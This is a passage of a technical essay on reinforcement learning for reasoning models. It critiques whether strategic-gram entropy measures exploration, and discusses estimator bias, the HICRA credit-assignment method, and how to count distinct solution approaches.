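Wang and colleagues argue that a model is actively exploring new strategies as long as H(S) stays high. The objections below, which they do not make, follow from the formulas and use invented numbers.

The most serious one concerns pooling, which means counting phrases from many problems together. If X stands for the problem a phrase comes from, the pooled entropy splits exactly into two parts:

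H(S) = H(S|X) + I(S;X)

H(S|X) is the average entropy of the phrases within a problem, with each problem weighted by its share of all the phrases. The mutual information I(S;X) measures how much the choice of phrase depends on the problem.

In a simple example, two problems supply equal numbers of phrases. Early in training, the model uses phrase A 90% of the time and phrase B 10% of the time on both problems. H(S) is 0.47 bits, all of it from variety within each problem. Later, the model uses only A on one problem and only B on the other. H(S) has more than doubled to 1 bit, but the variety within each problem has fallen to zero.

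This change may well be an improvement, since the model could have learned which plan suits which problem. However, it is not the kind of exploration that matters for reinforcement learning. GRPO compares several answers to the same problem, and if they all follow the same plan, their rewards do not indicate whether another plan would have worked better.

Pooling also gives more weight to problems with longer solutions. Suppose the model uses only A on one problem and only B on the other. At first, solutions to the A problem contain nine times as many planning phrases, so the pooled shares are 90% and 10% and H(S) is 0.47 bits. If solutions to the B problem grow during training until they contain as many, H(S) rises to 1 bit, even though the model still uses the same phrase on each problem.

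Whether this objection applies depends on what Wang and colleagues pooled. Neither the front page of their public code repository nor their project page makes this clear. They most likely pooled over many problems, because they attribute the stability of their curves to the large number of categories in the frequency distribution. A handful of planning phrases from a single solution could not fill about 250 categories.

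The obvious fix is to compute the entropy separately for each problem and average the results, but this can still confuse variety within solutions with variety between them. If two solutions to one problem each use A and B equally often, the entropy within the problem is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if one solution uses only A and the other only B. The solutions differ from each other only in the second case. In the first, each contains the same mixture, perhaps because the model tries one thing and then another.

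To separate these cases, we can split the entropy once more, with T standing for the individual trace:

H(S) = H(S|T) + I(S;T|X) + I(S;X)

The terms measure variety within a trace, differences between traces for the same problem, and differences between problems. The second, I(S;T|X), comes closest to what researchers usually mean by trying different strategies. In the example, it is 0 bits when both attempts contain the same mixture of phrases and 1 bit when they use different phrases. H(S) alone does not determine its value.

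### Longer traces look more varied

Researchers never know a model's true phrase probabilities, so they put the observed shares into the entropy formula instead. This is called the plug-in estimate, and it is too low on average. For example, a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If you toss it twice, half the time the tosses agree and the estimate is 0, and half the time they differ and it is 1 bit, so the average estimate is 0.5 bits. With four tosses, the average is 0.78 bits. The same coin appears more varied because the sample is bigger.

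*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives the approximate size of the error. For K possible phrases and N observed ones, the average estimate is too low by about

(K − 1) / 2N nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits. For a list of 300 phrases, somewhat longer than the published list of strategic grams, the error is about 0.15 nats when N is 1,000 and 0.03 nats when N is 5,000. If a model writes 5,000 planning phrases instead of 1,000, with the same probabilities, its measured entropy rises by about 0.12 nats, or 0.17 bits, and the effective number of phrases appears to grow by 13%.

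Reasoning usually gets longer during reinforcement learning, so this bias tends to raise H(S) as accuracy improves. But it cannot explain a large rise in a well-sampled measurement. DeepSeek-R1's training used 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step. If each answer contains ten planning phrases, one step supplies 5,120 phrases. The error for 300 possible phrases is then only 0.03 nats, so longer answers could raise H(S) by at most that much through this bias. However, the formula assumes independent draws, and a model that has just written "wait" may be more likely to write it again. Such repetition makes a sample less informative than its size suggests, so the true error may be larger.

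The simplest fix is to compare samples of equal size. If an early version of the model produces 1,000 phrases and a later version 5,000, we can draw 1,000 at random from the later set, compute the entropy, and average over many draws. Both estimates will still be too low, but by about the same amount if the phrase probabilities have not changed.

Another option is to correct the estimate. The Miller–Madow correction, as *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023) presents it, adds (N₀ − 1)/2N, where N₀ is the number of different phrases observed. For the coin tossed twice, this raises the average estimate from 0.5 to 0.68 bits, still well short of 1.

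The Chao–Shen correction also allows for phrases that have not appeared yet. It relies on an estimate of coverage, which *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (2013) describes as the share of the total probability that the observed categories account for. If a sample of 1,000 planning phrases contains 200 distinct phrases, 40 of which occur only once, the estimated coverage is 1 − 40/1,000, or 96%, and the estimated number of distinct phrases in the model's repertoire is 200/0.96, or about 208.

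McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) tested such corrections in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. They estimated semantic entropy in the earlier sense by grouping ten answers to each question by meaning, and compared the results with a reference value from 100 answers. The plug-in estimate was too low on average. The Chao–Shen correction brought the estimates closer to the reference for all twenty combinations of five models and four question sets, and their modified version did better still. For Llama-3.1-8B on one set of reading questions, the mean squared error was 0.78 with the plug-in estimate, 0.60 with Chao–Shen and 0.50 with their version.

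The fix for pooling makes the sample-size problem worse, because computing entropy within each problem divides the 5,120 phrases into 32 groups of 160. Even if the model could use only 50 different phrases on a given problem, the error would be about 0.15 nats, five times as large as for the pooled data. *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) shows that the plug-in estimate is reliable in general only when observations far outnumber categories, and here there are only about three times as many observations as categories.

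Small samples also distort the split between the two parts of H(S), making the entropy within problems look too small and the mutual information too large. In the extreme case, if each problem supplies only one phrase, the measured entropy within problems is zero, and all the variety appears to come from differences between problems, even if the model picks its phrases without regard to the problem.

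Corrections cannot make estimates reliable when samples are much too small. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compared four corrections for estimates of mutual information in neural networks. When there were few categories relative to the number of samples, the Miller–Madow correction averaged 0.11 bits, less than the variation between repeated runs. When there were many, it averaged 3.7 bits and made the corrected values negative, which is impossible for mutual information. The other corrections also failed there, but less obviously.

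A more dependable check is to shuffle the labels, assigning each phrase to a random problem while keeping the number of phrases per problem the same. Shuffling removes any real connection between phrase and problem, so any mutual information that remains is an estimate of the bias. The best remedy is more data. Researchers could sample a few hundred solutions to each of a fixed set of problems from every saved version of the model, instead of relying on the sixteen or so that training already produces.

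### Order and synonyms

H(S) depends only on how often phrases occur, so it does not measure whether a model always uses them in the same order. Suppose a model always writes "let's denote", then "consider the case where", then "let me verify", once each. The three phrases are equally common, so H(S) is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. A second model that writes the same three phrases in a random order each time has the same H(S). If we treat each whole sequence as one outcome, the first model has an entropy of 0 bits and the second has log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

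Measuring whole sequences would fix this, but the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. With 20 phrases, there are 8,000 possible sequences of three, so this approach needs much more data. A practical compromise is to measure the conditional entropy of the next planning phrase given the current one. For the fixed routine, this would be zero within a trace.

H(S) is also sensitive to differences in wording unrelated to strategy. The published list includes "let me verify", "let's double-check", "let's check our work" and "let's validate this". Suppose such checks make up a fifth of a model's planning phrases. If the model switches from using one of these wordings to using all four equally often, H(S) rises by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 bits, although its approach to the problems has not changed. Some entries also contain others, as "this means that" contains "this means",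 so H(S) depends on whether a program counts one occurrence of the longer phrase as two.

Counting clusters of phrases with the same meaning, rather than individual phrases, would reduce the problem. The clustering step that Wang and colleagues use to build their list can form these clusters. In the example with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, suppose the last three phrases are synonyms. Merging them gives shares of 70% and 30% and lowers the entropy from 1.36 to 0.88 bits, so about a third of the original value came from wording alone.

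How finely to divide the clusters is still a matter of judgement. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998". Their method put these answers into separate clusters and wrongly treated the model as uncertain. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make with planning phrases. "Let me verify" may introduce a repeated calculation or a test with a different method, and a cluster of checking phrases would merge the two.

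### What follows a rare phrase

Small samples distort the estimate of H(P|S) much more than the estimate of H(S), because H(P|S) requires a separate distribution of continuations for every planning phrase. If "my previous step was flawed" occurs once in the data, the measured entropy of what follows is 0 bits. If it occurs three times, the measured entropy is at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, even if a hundred different continuations were equally likely.

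Weighting by frequency does not solve this, even though it makes rare phrases count for less. A strategic gram that occurs nₛ times and has Kₛ possible continuations has an error of about (Kₛ − 1)/2nₛ nats, and its weight in the average is nₛ/N. Its contribution to the total error is the product of the two, (Kₛ − 1)/2N, which does not depend on nₛ. As far as this approximation holds, rare grams therefore contribute as much to the total error as common ones.

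With 300 strategic grams, 50 possible continuations for each and 5,000 observations, the formula gives a total error for H(P|S) of 300 × 49/10,000, or about 1.5 nats, compared with 0.03 nats for H(S) from the same data. The approximation is unreliable at this sample size because each gram has on average only about 17 observations for its 50 continuations, but the comparison still shows that H(P|S) needs much more data than H(S).

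Longer traces provide more observations, which tends to raise the measured H(P|S) even when diversity has not changed. A reported rise may therefore be partly or wholly an artefact. A reported fall despite longer traces is better evidence of a real change, since the model's continuations must have become predictable enough to outweigh the bias.

Restricting the calculation to common grams, for example those that occur at least 500 times in the output of every version of the model, removes much of the error. Sampling the same number of occurrences of each gram from every version makes the comparison fairer still. But the restriction leaves out rare phrases such as "this isn't leading anywhere", which may include some of the most interesting changes of direction.

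## Whether n-gram diversity rises with accuracy and reasoning length

Wang and colleagues tracked these measures as eight models trained and found that strategic-gram entropy usually rose together with accuracy and reasoning length. The text-only models, including versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, trained on mathematics problems from two public collections, DAPO and DeepScaleR. The vision-language models, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B and MiMO-VL-7B, trained on a third collection, ViRL39K. The study appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

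### The two phases

Wang and colleagues tracked each model's confidence with token entropy and perplexity. Perplexity is 1 divided by the average probability (the geometric mean) that a model gives to the tokens of a text. If a model's average probability on execution tokens rises from 0.8 to 0.9, its perplexity on them falls from 1.25 to 1.11. They divide perplexity by its value at the start of training, so this change would appear as a drop from 1 to 0.89. This lets them compare planning and execution tokens, which start from different levels.

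Early in training, the perplexity of execution tokens dropped sharply and then levelled off. The researchers think a model must become reliable at routine steps before better planning can help, because a single calculation error can make the final answer wrong.

In the second phase, strategic-gram entropy rose steadily, answers got longer and accuracy kept improving, while the conditional entropy of the procedural phrases that follow a strategic gram stayed flat. Wang and colleagues reason that a model that can already do arithmetic gains little from doing it in more ways, so further progress has to come from new combinations of routine steps. On their account, an "aha moment" occurs when a model finds a useful strategy and training reinforces it. They attribute the longer reasoning to added checks, case distinctions and fresh starts. The two phases overlap, and the researchers describe the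 second as the main source of advanced performance.

Perplexity and token entropy do not measure whether a step is correct. Both fall in the same way whether a model becomes certain of a wrong substitution or learns the right one. The flat conditional entropy may be better evidence than it looks for the claim that execution does not become more varied. Longer traces push this estimate up, so a flat curve may hide a real fall.

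### Models that skip a phase or stall

The first phase was short or absent in several models. Strategic-gram entropy and accuracy both rose almost from the first step in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, both vision-language models, and a Llama model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that strong models such as Qwen3-4B-Instruct already had the routine skills, and that current vision-language models learn the public training problems quickly.

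Llama-3.1-8B-Base grew more confident in execution, but its planning did not then become more diverse, and its accuracy stalled and eventually fell. The researchers hypothesize that the early focus on correctness removed variety the model would have needed later. However, their descriptions of the Llama curves do not fully agree. One caption describes Llama's planning diversity as rising after a while, and another passage lists Llama-3.1-8B among the models whose accuracy rose steadily. These descriptions may refer to different versions of the model or different stretches of training.

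The contrast between the two Llama models resembles a result from the Countdown experiments of Gandhi and colleagues, in which Llama caught up with Qwen only after training on examples of checking and backtracking. In both cases, a model did well under reinforcement learning after it had imitated text full of planning language, so it is hard to credit reinforcement learning alone with the strategies. Uniform planning may not be why Llama-3.1-8B-Base stalled, though, because the distilled model had also imitated many complete solutions, which could have improved its calculation as much as its planning.

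These exceptions make the two-phase account hard to refute, because it covers models that go through both phases, models that begin in the second, and a model that never reaches the second. A model whose planning became less varied while its accuracy kept rising would be clear evidence against the account.

### Which errors disappeared

The curves describe wording, whereas the GPT-4o error study mentioned earlier looks at why solutions failed. Wang and colleagues first read a number of failures themselves and drew up four possible causes. GPT-4o then received each problem with a reference solution and the failed attempt, and had to choose the most important cause:

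- the attempt was unrelated to the problem or showed no basic understanding of it
- the plan was sound but a calculation, substitution or similar step went wrong
- the high-level plan was flawed
- the answer was acceptable after all

Planning errors fell most, but the other errors did not fall at all in Qwen2.5-7B-Base. This seems to contradict the claim that execution improves in the first phase. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the model did get better at execution, but still could not produce correct answers when its plan was wrong.

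They could add that a model can get better at calculation even if its number of calculation errors stays constant. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 40 fail because of the plan, 20 fail because of a calculation, and 40 are correct. A third of the 60 answers with a sound plan therefore contain a calculation error. Later in training, 20 fail because of the plan, 20 fail because of a calculation, and 60 are correct. There are still 20 calculation errors, but they now affect only a quarter of the 80 answers with a sound plan.

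For the other models, a larger fall in planning errors means less if they made more of those errors to begin with. If a model starts with 60 planning errors and 20 others, and training halves both, planning errors fall by 30 and the others by 10, even though training has not favoured planning. The judge's instructions may also bias the result. GPT-4o was told that complex problems call for "high-level plans, strategic moves or regular self-critiques", so it could classify an unchecked calculation slip as a planning error. If the model then learns to add checks, planning errors will fall even if it approaches the problems the same way. The study supports the view that training changes more than arithmetic, but it does not measure how many strategies a model has.

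### Extra credit for planning phrases

If planning is the bottleneck, training should go better when it concentrates on planning tokens. Wang and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea, Hierarchy-Aware Credit Assignment (HICRA). It leaves the advantage A of an execution token as GRPO computes it, but gives a planning token

A + 0.2 |A|

HICRA rewards planning phrases more in correct answers, where an advantage of +1 becomes +1.2, and penalizes them less in wrong ones, where −1 becomes −0.8.

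The comparison below uses six mathematics benchmarks. The researchers averaged results over 32 samples per problem on the two AIME sets and over 4 on AMC23, which comes from another American competition.

| Starting model | AIME 2024 before training | AIME 2024, GRPO | AIME 2024, HICRA | Average gain of HICRA over GRPO, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 21.3% | 63.1% | 65.9% | 2.9 points |
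| Qwen3-4B-Base | 9.4% | 24.9% | 31.0% | 4.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 3.5% | 16.3% | 18.8% | 3.8 points |

HICRA scored higher than GRPO on every benchmark for all three models, though some gains were very small. On MATH500, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 95.8% with HICRA and 95.6% with GRPO, which left little room for improvement. The largest gain over GRPO was 8.4 points, for Qwen2.5-7B-Base on AMC23, where GRPO scored 46.7% and the untrained model 46.9%.

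Wang and colleagues give no error bars or repeated runs, but a later study, *DyJR* (2026), gives a rough idea of the noise. It trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO three times, on different data, and found standard deviations between runs of 1.8 points on AIME 2025, 1.5 on AMC23 and 1.4 on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 2 to 2.5 points. HICRA's gains for the same base model on these benchmarks were 3.8, 2.8 and 3.6 points, so none is conclusive alone. The average gain over all six benchmarks is stronger evidence, because averages over six benchmarks varied by only 0.2 to 0.3 points for the three other methods that *DyJR* repeated.

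It is less clear whether HICRA beats good training that doesn't treat planning tokens specially. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the results also include Open-Reasoner-Zero, an openly released model built on the same base, and its scores are identical to HICRA's on all six benchmarks. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence and may be a copying error. If the figures are right, HICRA outperformed the researchers' own GRPO run but not Open-Reasoner-Zero.

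On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HICRA gave no advantage over GRPO, and training became unstable. The strategic-gram entropy of the two runs moved in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues conclude that HICRA needs a model with reliable routine skills, because exploring plans doesn't help a model that cannot carry them out. This limit is plausible, but it also means that promoting planning phrases is not enough to raise accuracy.

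In the STRIDE comparison described earlier, which is an outside test, HICRA gained only 0.4 points over GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers who ran it were promoting a rival method and may have tuned HICRA less carefully, and they started from a different version of the model. Still, the result gives little support for a gain of three or four points. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for assigning credit to parts of an answer, reports that HICRA significantly outperforms uniform credit, but it is summarizing the original results, not a new test.

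### Why HICRA's higher entropy proves little

In the successful runs, HICRA produced higher strategic-gram entropy and higher accuracy than GRPO. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that strategic exploration drives the gains, but HICRA acts directly on the phrases used to compute that entropy.

In the example with three correct answers out of eight, GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77, which add up to zero over the eight answers. A planning phrase that appears once in every answer therefore gets no net push, if we ignore differences in context. Under HICRA, the same phrase gets +1.55 in each correct answer and −0.62 in each wrong one, for a total of 3 × 1.55 − 5 × 0.62 = +1.55. Training with HICRA makes the phrase more likely, even though it appears equally often in correct and wrong answers.

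HICRA can promote planning phrases that are more common in wrong answers than in correct ones. When half the answers in a group are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1, and HICRA makes a planning phrase less likely only if it is more than 1.5 times as common in wrong answers as in correct ones.

This bonus could raise or lower the entropy. If it mainly promotes phrases that are already common, the phrases' shares become less equal and the entropy falls. But it also reduces the penalty on phrases in failed attempts, which may keep rare phrases in use for longer and so raise the entropy. Either way, the same change to the training affects both HICRA's entropy and its accuracy, so their rising together does not establish that one caused the other.

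A bonus can also change the size of the update. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) notes that bonuses for high-entropy tokens alter an answer's total advantage unless researchers rescale it afterwards. HICRA's added term has the same form, though the effect may be minor because planning tokens are a small share of the text. A simple control would give the same bonus to equally common phrases with no planning function. If that worked as well as HICRA, planning could not explain HICRA's gains.

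Wang and colleagues partly address this by comparing HICRA with another way of encouraging variety. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, they added a reward for high token entropy at every position to GRPO. Token entropy rose and answers kept getting longer, but validation accuracy stagnated and ended below both GRPO and HICRA. The final scores were 16.0% on AIME 2024 and 9.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 16.3% and 11.4% for GRPO. *DyJR* reports a similar failure on Qwen3-4B-Base, where training with a token-entropy bonus averaged 29.7% and plain GRPO averaged 29.8%.

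This result is good evidence that indiscriminate randomness does not help, and it also shows answers getting longer without getting better. Yu, Li and Wu (2026) likewise found, in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, that token entropy did not rank six training methods by accuracy. The result does not show that variety in planning is what helps, because HICRA and the entropy bonus differ in much more than the kind of variety they encourage. The entropy bonus rewards uncertainty everywhere, including in arithmetic, where it can do direct harm.

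### Curves that rise together

The argument from the training curves has a more general weakness, which is that any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate. Suppose accuracy at four evenly spaced points in training is 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, while strategic-gram entropy is 5.0, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.6 bits. The two correlate perfectly, but accuracy correlates just as perfectly with the number of training steps. Stronger evidence would be that accuracy jumps when entropy does, or that, across many repeated runs, those with a larger rise in entropy also gain more accuracy.

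Length could explain part of the pattern, since longer traces slightly raise the measured entropy. A change in the mix of problems that supply the phrases could raise it further. Wang and colleagues also raised the length limit during training, from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, when more than 20% of answers reached it. An answer cut off before its final result earns no reward, so a higher limit can increase both length and accuracy without any new strategy. The longer answers would also contain more planning phrases.

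Wang and colleagues' strongest case for strategic-gram entropy comes from MiMO-VL-7B. Token entropy collapsed under both GRPO and HICRA, and Pass@8 on the training problems quickly reached its ceiling and no longer distinguished the two runs. Strategic-gram entropy stayed high and was higher for HICRA, which also ended with better accuracy. The researchers therefore consider strategic-gram entropy a more reliable indicator of exploration than token entropy or Pass@8.

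Pass@8 saturates because a model that solves a problem half the time has a 99.6% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, and a model that solves it 70% of the time has a 99.99% chance. Pass@8 therefore cannot separate two good models on problems that both can solve, though it would separate them on harder problems. The MiMO result is a fair criticism of Pass@8 on easy training data, but it is weak evidence that strategic-gram entropy predicts accuracy, because it compares only two runs. The run with higher entropy also had the higher score, which would happen half the time even if entropy were unrelated to accuracy.

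Wang and colleagues could answer that the entropy curves, the error study and HICRA all support their case, and that intervening on planning tokens improved results for the three Qwen models in the table. This is a reasonable argument for paying attention to planning language, but a weaker one for diversity. Only the entropy curves measure diversity, and their pattern has to hold in other training runs.

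### Planning words and length in other runs

Some other studies find more planning language as training proceeds. *SRPO* (2025) counted answers containing words for rechecking, hesitation or trying another approach, and found that reflection, correction and backtracking gradually became more frequent. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that a model trained on a single problem used "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate" more often after roughly 1,250 steps, at about the time its answers lengthened.

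In the same work, however, both reflection words and length declined when the training set had 1,200 problems instead of one. The choice of training data can even reverse the trend in length. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), researchers used GSPO, a relative of GRPO, to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which Wang and colleagues also used. Its answers became much shorter when it trained only on ViRL39K, the collection Wang and colleagues used for their vision-language models, but longer when the researchers added the DAPO mathematics problems. Length therefore depends on the data and the algorithm as well as on how sophisticated the model's strategies have become.

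Reinforcement learning can also make reflective language rarer. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sampled 256 answers to each MATH500 question from two small Qwen2.5 models before and after RLVR. The trained versions used substantially fewer phrases such as "wait", "verify" and "alternatively", with the fewest in their correct answers. Similarly, "wait" stayed rare while accuracy rose in nearly all of the 18 runs that Kou and colleagues examined.

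The correlation that Wang and colleagues describe between planning language and answer length also appears when accuracy has no room to improve. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) tracked how often the model used words such as "however" and "wait" on problems that it already solved every time. Both the use of these words and the length of the answers increased during training, just as they did on hard problems. The researchers' explanation is that the model learns to write these words on hard problems and then uses them everywhere, and that each one tends to start another stretch of reasoning.

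Better reasoning also doesn't have to be longer. *Shorter but not Worse* (2025) kept easy problems in the training mix to discourage long answers. Average length fell steadily during the first stage of training, and the model still reached strong accuracy. *Leash* (2025) used an adaptive length penalty and cut the average answer to AIME problems from 16,900 to 6,200 tokens during training.

In such runs, the change in planning language depends on the type of planning. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) trained models with rewards that favour short answers and tracked their behaviour on AIME 2024. Backtracking fell from over 30% to just above 10%, and words such as "wait" and "retry" became rarer per token. Verifying, listing cases and setting subgoals stayed about as common, with a slight increase in subgoals. A single entropy figure could therefore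 rise or fall, depending on how common each kind of phrase was at the start.

*Re²* (2026) sampled 128 answers per problem and found that longer answers were less often correct, both overall and within individual problems at different levels of difficulty. This does not mean that length causes mistakes, since a model that is stuck keeps writing. *Re²* also cut incorrect answers short and had the model continue from the cut. For most of them, keeping just the first 20% of the text already lowered the chance of success markedly. Many long answers are probably failed attempts to recover from a bad start, and phrases like "let's try a different approach" would be common in them. Planning language could therefore rise with accuracy during training and still be associated with wrong answers on any given problem.

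*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared models trained with different controls on reasoning length. Single answers in mathematics and coding were most accurate at an intermediate length. But the model's most frequent answer to a problem kept getting more accurate as reasoning got longer, even where the accuracy of single answers had stopped rising or begun to fall. Longer reasoning also made the model's individual answers vary more.

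In some tasks, the visible reasoning contributes little to the improvement. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) trained a model to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. When only the answer earned a reward, the responses quickly became short and token entropy dropped. With an additional reward for format, length and entropy stayed higher, and nearly all responses contained Python code, compared with 35.1% before training. The two versions reached similar accuracy, and the one that wrote code did not work through it to find its answer. From the text alone, they would seem to have learned very different methods.

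*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested this more directly by training models on the same tasks with and without a reasoning chain. The researchers scored how much the chain affected the answer and how well the answer could be verified from the chain alone. On tasks where both scores ended up low, training without reasoning produced similar gains. Where either score was high, training with reasoning had an accuracy advantage of about 0.18. Competition mathematics may well belong to the second group, so this does not refute Wang and colleagues. But without evidence that the wording of traces matters, a change in wording cannot be taken to explain a gain in accuracy.

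Most of these studies count how often models use planning words, not how evenly they use different phrases. Wang and colleagues could fairly object that a model that drops half of its "wait"s may end up with a more varied mix of phrases. That objection doesn't apply to reasoning length, which Wang and colleagues also treat as a sign of more sophisticated strategy.

### Falling n-gram diversity in the same base model

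The closest check on the entropy curves comes from *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect whether a model was trained on a given problem. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base, one of the models in Wang and colleagues' study, with GRPO and with DAPO for 200 steps on the DAPO problems. At several points during training, they sampled 32 answers to each of 300 training problems and counted the distinct n-grams of one to five tokens. To correct for length, they divided the count by the number of distinct n-grams expected in a text of that size.

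In this run, n-gram diversity fell steadily under both algorithms, among the answers to a single problem and across the pooled answers to all 300. The pooled decline matters because growing differences between problems could have explained how pooled entropy rises while each problem's answers become more alike. Diversity fell under DAPO even though that algorithm lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster, a feature meant to encourage exploration. Wang and colleagues' version of GRPO included the same feature, so the feature cannot explain why they saw a rise.

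They could reply that this measure covers all the text, which is mostly execution, and that they expect execution to become more uniform. Part of the data supports them, because most of the convergence was in execution. Zhang and colleagues also looked at three-token phrases that appeared in at least half of the answers to a problem, and had GPT-4o sort them. The number of fragments of algebra and other problem-specific reasoning grew fastest, from 856 at step 50 to 4,673 at step 200 on training problems. On problems the model had not practised, it rose from 840 to 3,476.

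Stock phrases also became more repetitive, though more slowly. The researchers call these phrases boilerplate and give examples such as "let's denote the", "we need to" and "therefore". All of these contain or match entries on the list of strategic grams, which the other team counts as planning. The number of phrases shared by half of the answers grew, which suggests that the planning language was converging along with the algebra. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model that writes more planning phrases per answer will also have more of them in common between answers. Computing strategic-gram entropy on the same samples, separately for each problem and with equal numbers of phrases at each step, would show whether the planning phrases became more or less varied.

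Counting strategies instead of phrases gives a result that the two-phase account has trouble explaining. In *DyJR*, a language model read 16 complete answers to each of 50 problems and grouped them by mathematical strategy. GRPO raised the average benchmark score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 18.6% to 29.8%, while the number of strategies per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.3. *DyJR*'s own method, which discourages the model from abandoning recent successful solutions, kept 2.2 strategies per problem and scored 34.1%. Both trained models were more accurate and less diverse than the base model, but the more diverse of the two was also the more accurate. HICRA's advantage over GRPO could be similar, so higher diversity than GRPO would not show that the model had more strategies than before training.

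## Whether models use more or fewer approaches to the same problem after training

A model can vary its planning phrases while solving every problem the same way, so some researchers count solution methods instead. The fall from 2.6 to 1.3 strategies per problem in *DyJR* comes from such a count. The importance of that fall depends on what makes two solutions count as different and how well a language model can judge that.

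### What counts as a different approach

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, define approach-level diversity as the variety of strategies among correct solutions to the same problem. Two solutions follow different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of three ways:

- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
- the way they set up the problem, such as defining an auxiliary function or substituting directly
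- the viewpoint, such as placing a figure on coordinates or reasoning from its shape

In one of their examples, triangle ABC has sides AB = 9, BC = 12 and AC = 15, and the task is to find the length of CD, which bisects the angle at C and meets AB at D. The researchers show six correct solutions by Qwen3-8B-Base. All six first find that AD = 5 and DB = 4. Four then put the side lengths into a formula for angle bisectors, one uses Stewart's theorem, and one uses the law of cosines. Under the definition, these are three approaches, even though the four formula solutions differ in their headings, their level of detail and whether they call the unknown x or k.

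None of the six solutions uses a fourth approach. Since 9² + 12² = 15², the triangle has a right angle at B, so Pythagoras gives CD² = 12² + 4² = 160 directly. Four of the solutions mention the right angle but don't use it. Two of those four wrongly place it at A but still reach the correct answer, 4√10, because their calculations don't depend on it.

To test whether people can apply the definition, Lee and colleagues asked 17 annotators with engineering-related degrees to compare 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 MATH problems. Two annotators labelled each pair, and they agreed 80% of the time. The researchers had chosen the pairs so that about half would share an approach, which puts chance agreement at about 50%. Agreement reached 91% in algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, so the boundary between approaches is often unclear outside algebra.

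### Why distances between texts fail

The usual measures of diversity compare the text of solutions. Bigram distance is the share of two-word sequences that two solutions do not have in common. Embedding distance compares their embeddings, numerical representations of meaning like those Wang and colleagues used to cluster phrases. When Lee and colleagues checked both measures against the human labels, they found some pairs with the same approach far apart and some with different approaches close together.

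One cause is that correct solutions often restate the same conditions, begin with the same steps and format the answer alike. On a typical problem in the set, a word in one solution appeared, on average, in 61% of the correct solutions. In the triangle example, every solution derives AD = 5 and DB = 4 from the same ratio, and the approaches differ only in the last few lines. Both distances were much worse at telling approaches apart on problems where solutions shared a lot of text.

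The other cause is paraphrase. The researchers rewrote solutions without changing the approach, for example by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. After even light rewriting, two solutions with the same approach were farther apart than two original solutions with different approaches.

They then tested five measures on a harder task. The measures were the two distances, a score for overlapping wording, the share of distinct equations, and a method in which a language model first divides each solution into steps. Each test compares two sets of four correct solutions. One set contains one more approach than the other, and a good measure should score it higher. The sets contain one and two approaches in the first tier, two and three in the second, and three and four in the third. All five measures did well in the first tier and much worse in the other two. Using other embedding models or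 harder problems didn't help. These measures can therefore detect that a model has more than one approach, but they are poor at detecting whether it has two or three.

Strategic-gram entropy was not among the five. It ignores calculations and restated conditions, so shared setup should affect it less, but paraphrasing can affect it just as much. It also has a weakness of its own, because names like "Stewart's theorem" and "law of cosines", which distinguish the triangle solutions, probably occur in too few solutions to make Wang and colleagues' list.

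### A language model as judge

Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 group correct solutions by approach. The model first sorted batches of up to eight solutions, then compared one representative from each group and merged the groups that matched. With early versions of the prompt, it separated solutions that differed only in notation or in a final check. The researchers therefore told it to merge in unclear cases, which makes the resulting counts more likely to be too low than too high.

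The judge agreed with the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. It disagreed on only two of the 64 pairs where both annotators had agreed, so it matched the final label on just 6 of the 16 disputed pairs, which the researchers had settled themselves. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also reached 85% overall, but made more errors on the clear pairs and fewer on the disputed ones. Such judges are reliable when the difference is obvious, and their averages over many problems are more trustworthy than their verdicts on single problems.

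To exclude problems that allow only one sensible approach, the researchers also kept only those for which GPT-5.2 could propose at least three distinct approaches that a small model, Qwen3-4B, could carry out successfully. About a third of the MATH training problems passed, as did nearly half of OlympiadBench, a harder collection, but only 9 of 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Training therefore has little diversity of approach to reduce on most easy problems.

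### Fewer approaches after GRPO

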